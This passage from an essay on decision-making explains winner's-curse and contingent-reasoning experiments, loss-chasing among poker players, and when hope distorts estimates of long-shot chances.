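People could overbid in auctions because they have mistaken beliefs about other bidders. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this explanation with a task that had no other bidders. Each participant bid on one of 100 face-down cards, with values spread evenly from about 0 to 100. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times that value. Otherwise, the participant paid and received nothing.

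A bid of 60 buys only cards worth 60 or less. Their average value is 30, so the buyer receives 45 on average and loses 15. The bid may look profitable because the average of all the cards is 50, for which a buyer would receive 75. When any bid up to 100 succeeds, the buyer loses a quarter of it on average, so the best bid is zero. In earlier experiments with a human seller, people typically bid between 50 and 75.

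Charness and Levin also tried a version with only two values, 20 and 119, each equally likely. The two sensible candidates are easy to compare:

- Bidding 20 gains 10 half the time, for an average profit of 5.
- Bidding 119 gains 59.5 half the time and loses 89 the other half, for an average loss of 14.75.

In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019), only 48.7% of participants bid 20 in the first round. But when Charness and Levin rewrote the bidding problem as a choice between lotteries that listed the possible results, about 80% chose correctly. The bidding problem had no rival bidder to misjudge, and most of the trouble therefore came from working out what a bid would lead to.

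Experience can help. Charness and Levin cite earlier findings that very experienced bidders avoid the winner's curse, and that professionals mostly avoid it in familiar roles but often don't in unfamiliar ones. An expert at Magic may therefore be good at playing to outs in Magic but not elsewhere.

Martínez-Marquina and colleagues asked whether uncertainty itself is part of the difficulty. In one treatment, 188 people recruited online bid for a company that was equally likely to have a low or a high value, such as 20 or 120. In the other, 183 people made a single bid that applied to two companies, one with each value. As before, a successful bidder received one and a half times a company's value. The researchers doubled the payoffs in the first treatment, so each bid had the same average payoff in both.

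With values of 20 and 120, a bid of 20 on the two companies buys only the cheaper one and gains 10. A bid of 120 buys both, gaining 60 on one and losing 90 on the other, for a net loss of 30. With the single uncertain company, the same two bids also gain 10 and lose 30 on average, but the bidder has to combine two possible results, only one of which will happen.

Participants counted as choosing correctly if they made the low bid in five consecutive rounds like this one, then the high bid in five more where the values were closer together and the high bid was better. Of those bidding on two companies, 41.5% did so, compared with 19.7% of those bidding on one uncertain company. In a third group, 428 people bid on a single company whose value they knew, and 62.6% consistently bid correctly. Removing the uncertainty therefore closed about half the gap between the uncertain problem and the single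 company of known value.

The advice participants wrote for others suggests why. With two companies, 52.5% mentioned all four combinations of bid and value, but with one uncertain company only 26.6% did. So it might help someone with a long shot to imagine 100 copies of the situation, one for each equally likely case, and count how many each plan would win. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues did not test this with that many cases, and a long list has its own difficulties.

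Niederle and Vespa have since surveyed this research and connected the same failure to poor decisions outside the laboratory. But the experiments here don't test Collman's worry about unknown and false outs, because every participant had a complete list of the possible cases. Some rounds of the earlier voting experiments did involve long shots. The computers' rules made the participant's vote decisive between 1.8% and 45% of the time, depending on the round, but participants could work out that chance.

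The mistake in the elections was also the opposite of a desperate gamble. People who voted White planned for the most likely world, where their vote made no difference, and neglected the one where it did. They would have benefited from playing to their outs. Whether people overestimate a 1% chance, or believe in outs that don't exist, is a separate question.

### Long shots for the wrong reasons

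Some people take long shots because they hate to lose. In *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (2009), Gary Smith, Michael Levere and Robert Kurtzman found that experienced players typically became less cautious after losing a big pot, apparently hoping for lucky cards that would win the money back. This fits a suggestion by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people who haven't accepted a loss will take gambles they would normally refuse. Smith and his colleagues inferred the motive from how people played, so some players may have had other reasons.

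In a cash game, an earlier loss doesn't change the odds or the prize in the next hand. The $50 call in the earlier flush example loses about $20.70 on average, whether the player is $1,000 ahead or behind for the evening. Someone who makes ten such calls to recover a loss will add about $207 to it on average.

Being behind gave Jones a better reason to take a risk because it had removed most of the slower ways to win, which changed the best play. A losing player can check for this by asking how being behind has changed the results still available. If it has changed only how the player feels, the player should make the same choice as before.

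Charness and Levin suspect that some of the 20% who chose the worse lottery did so because they enjoy gambling. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also gave their participants three choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In one, the safer lottery gave an even chance of 0 or 20 points, and the riskier gave an even chance of losing 180 or winning 120. The riskier lottery had the lower average payoff in all three, but about 30% of people chose it at least once, and about 10% chose it every time. In the group with one uncertain company, people who took more of these gambles were more likely to make bids that no attitude to risk could justify, so some of them were probably confused.

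Commenters on Ladish's post also worried about motives. One suspected that people liked the slogan mainly because it was less depressing than "dying with dignity", rather than because it led them to anything useful. Another thought that choosing it for emotional reasons would make it harder to see the world accurately. Ladish is open about wanting hope. He writes that thinking about a good future helps him get up in the morning, and that people can keep hoping while accepting that the odds are bad.

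Hope of that kind is a problem when it affects someone's estimates, but not when it affects only how hard they work. In the earlier comparison, where unknown outs had a total chance of 2%, someone who thought the known out had a 50% chance of being real should have prepared generally. If hope raised that estimate to 60%, the devoted plan would look better.
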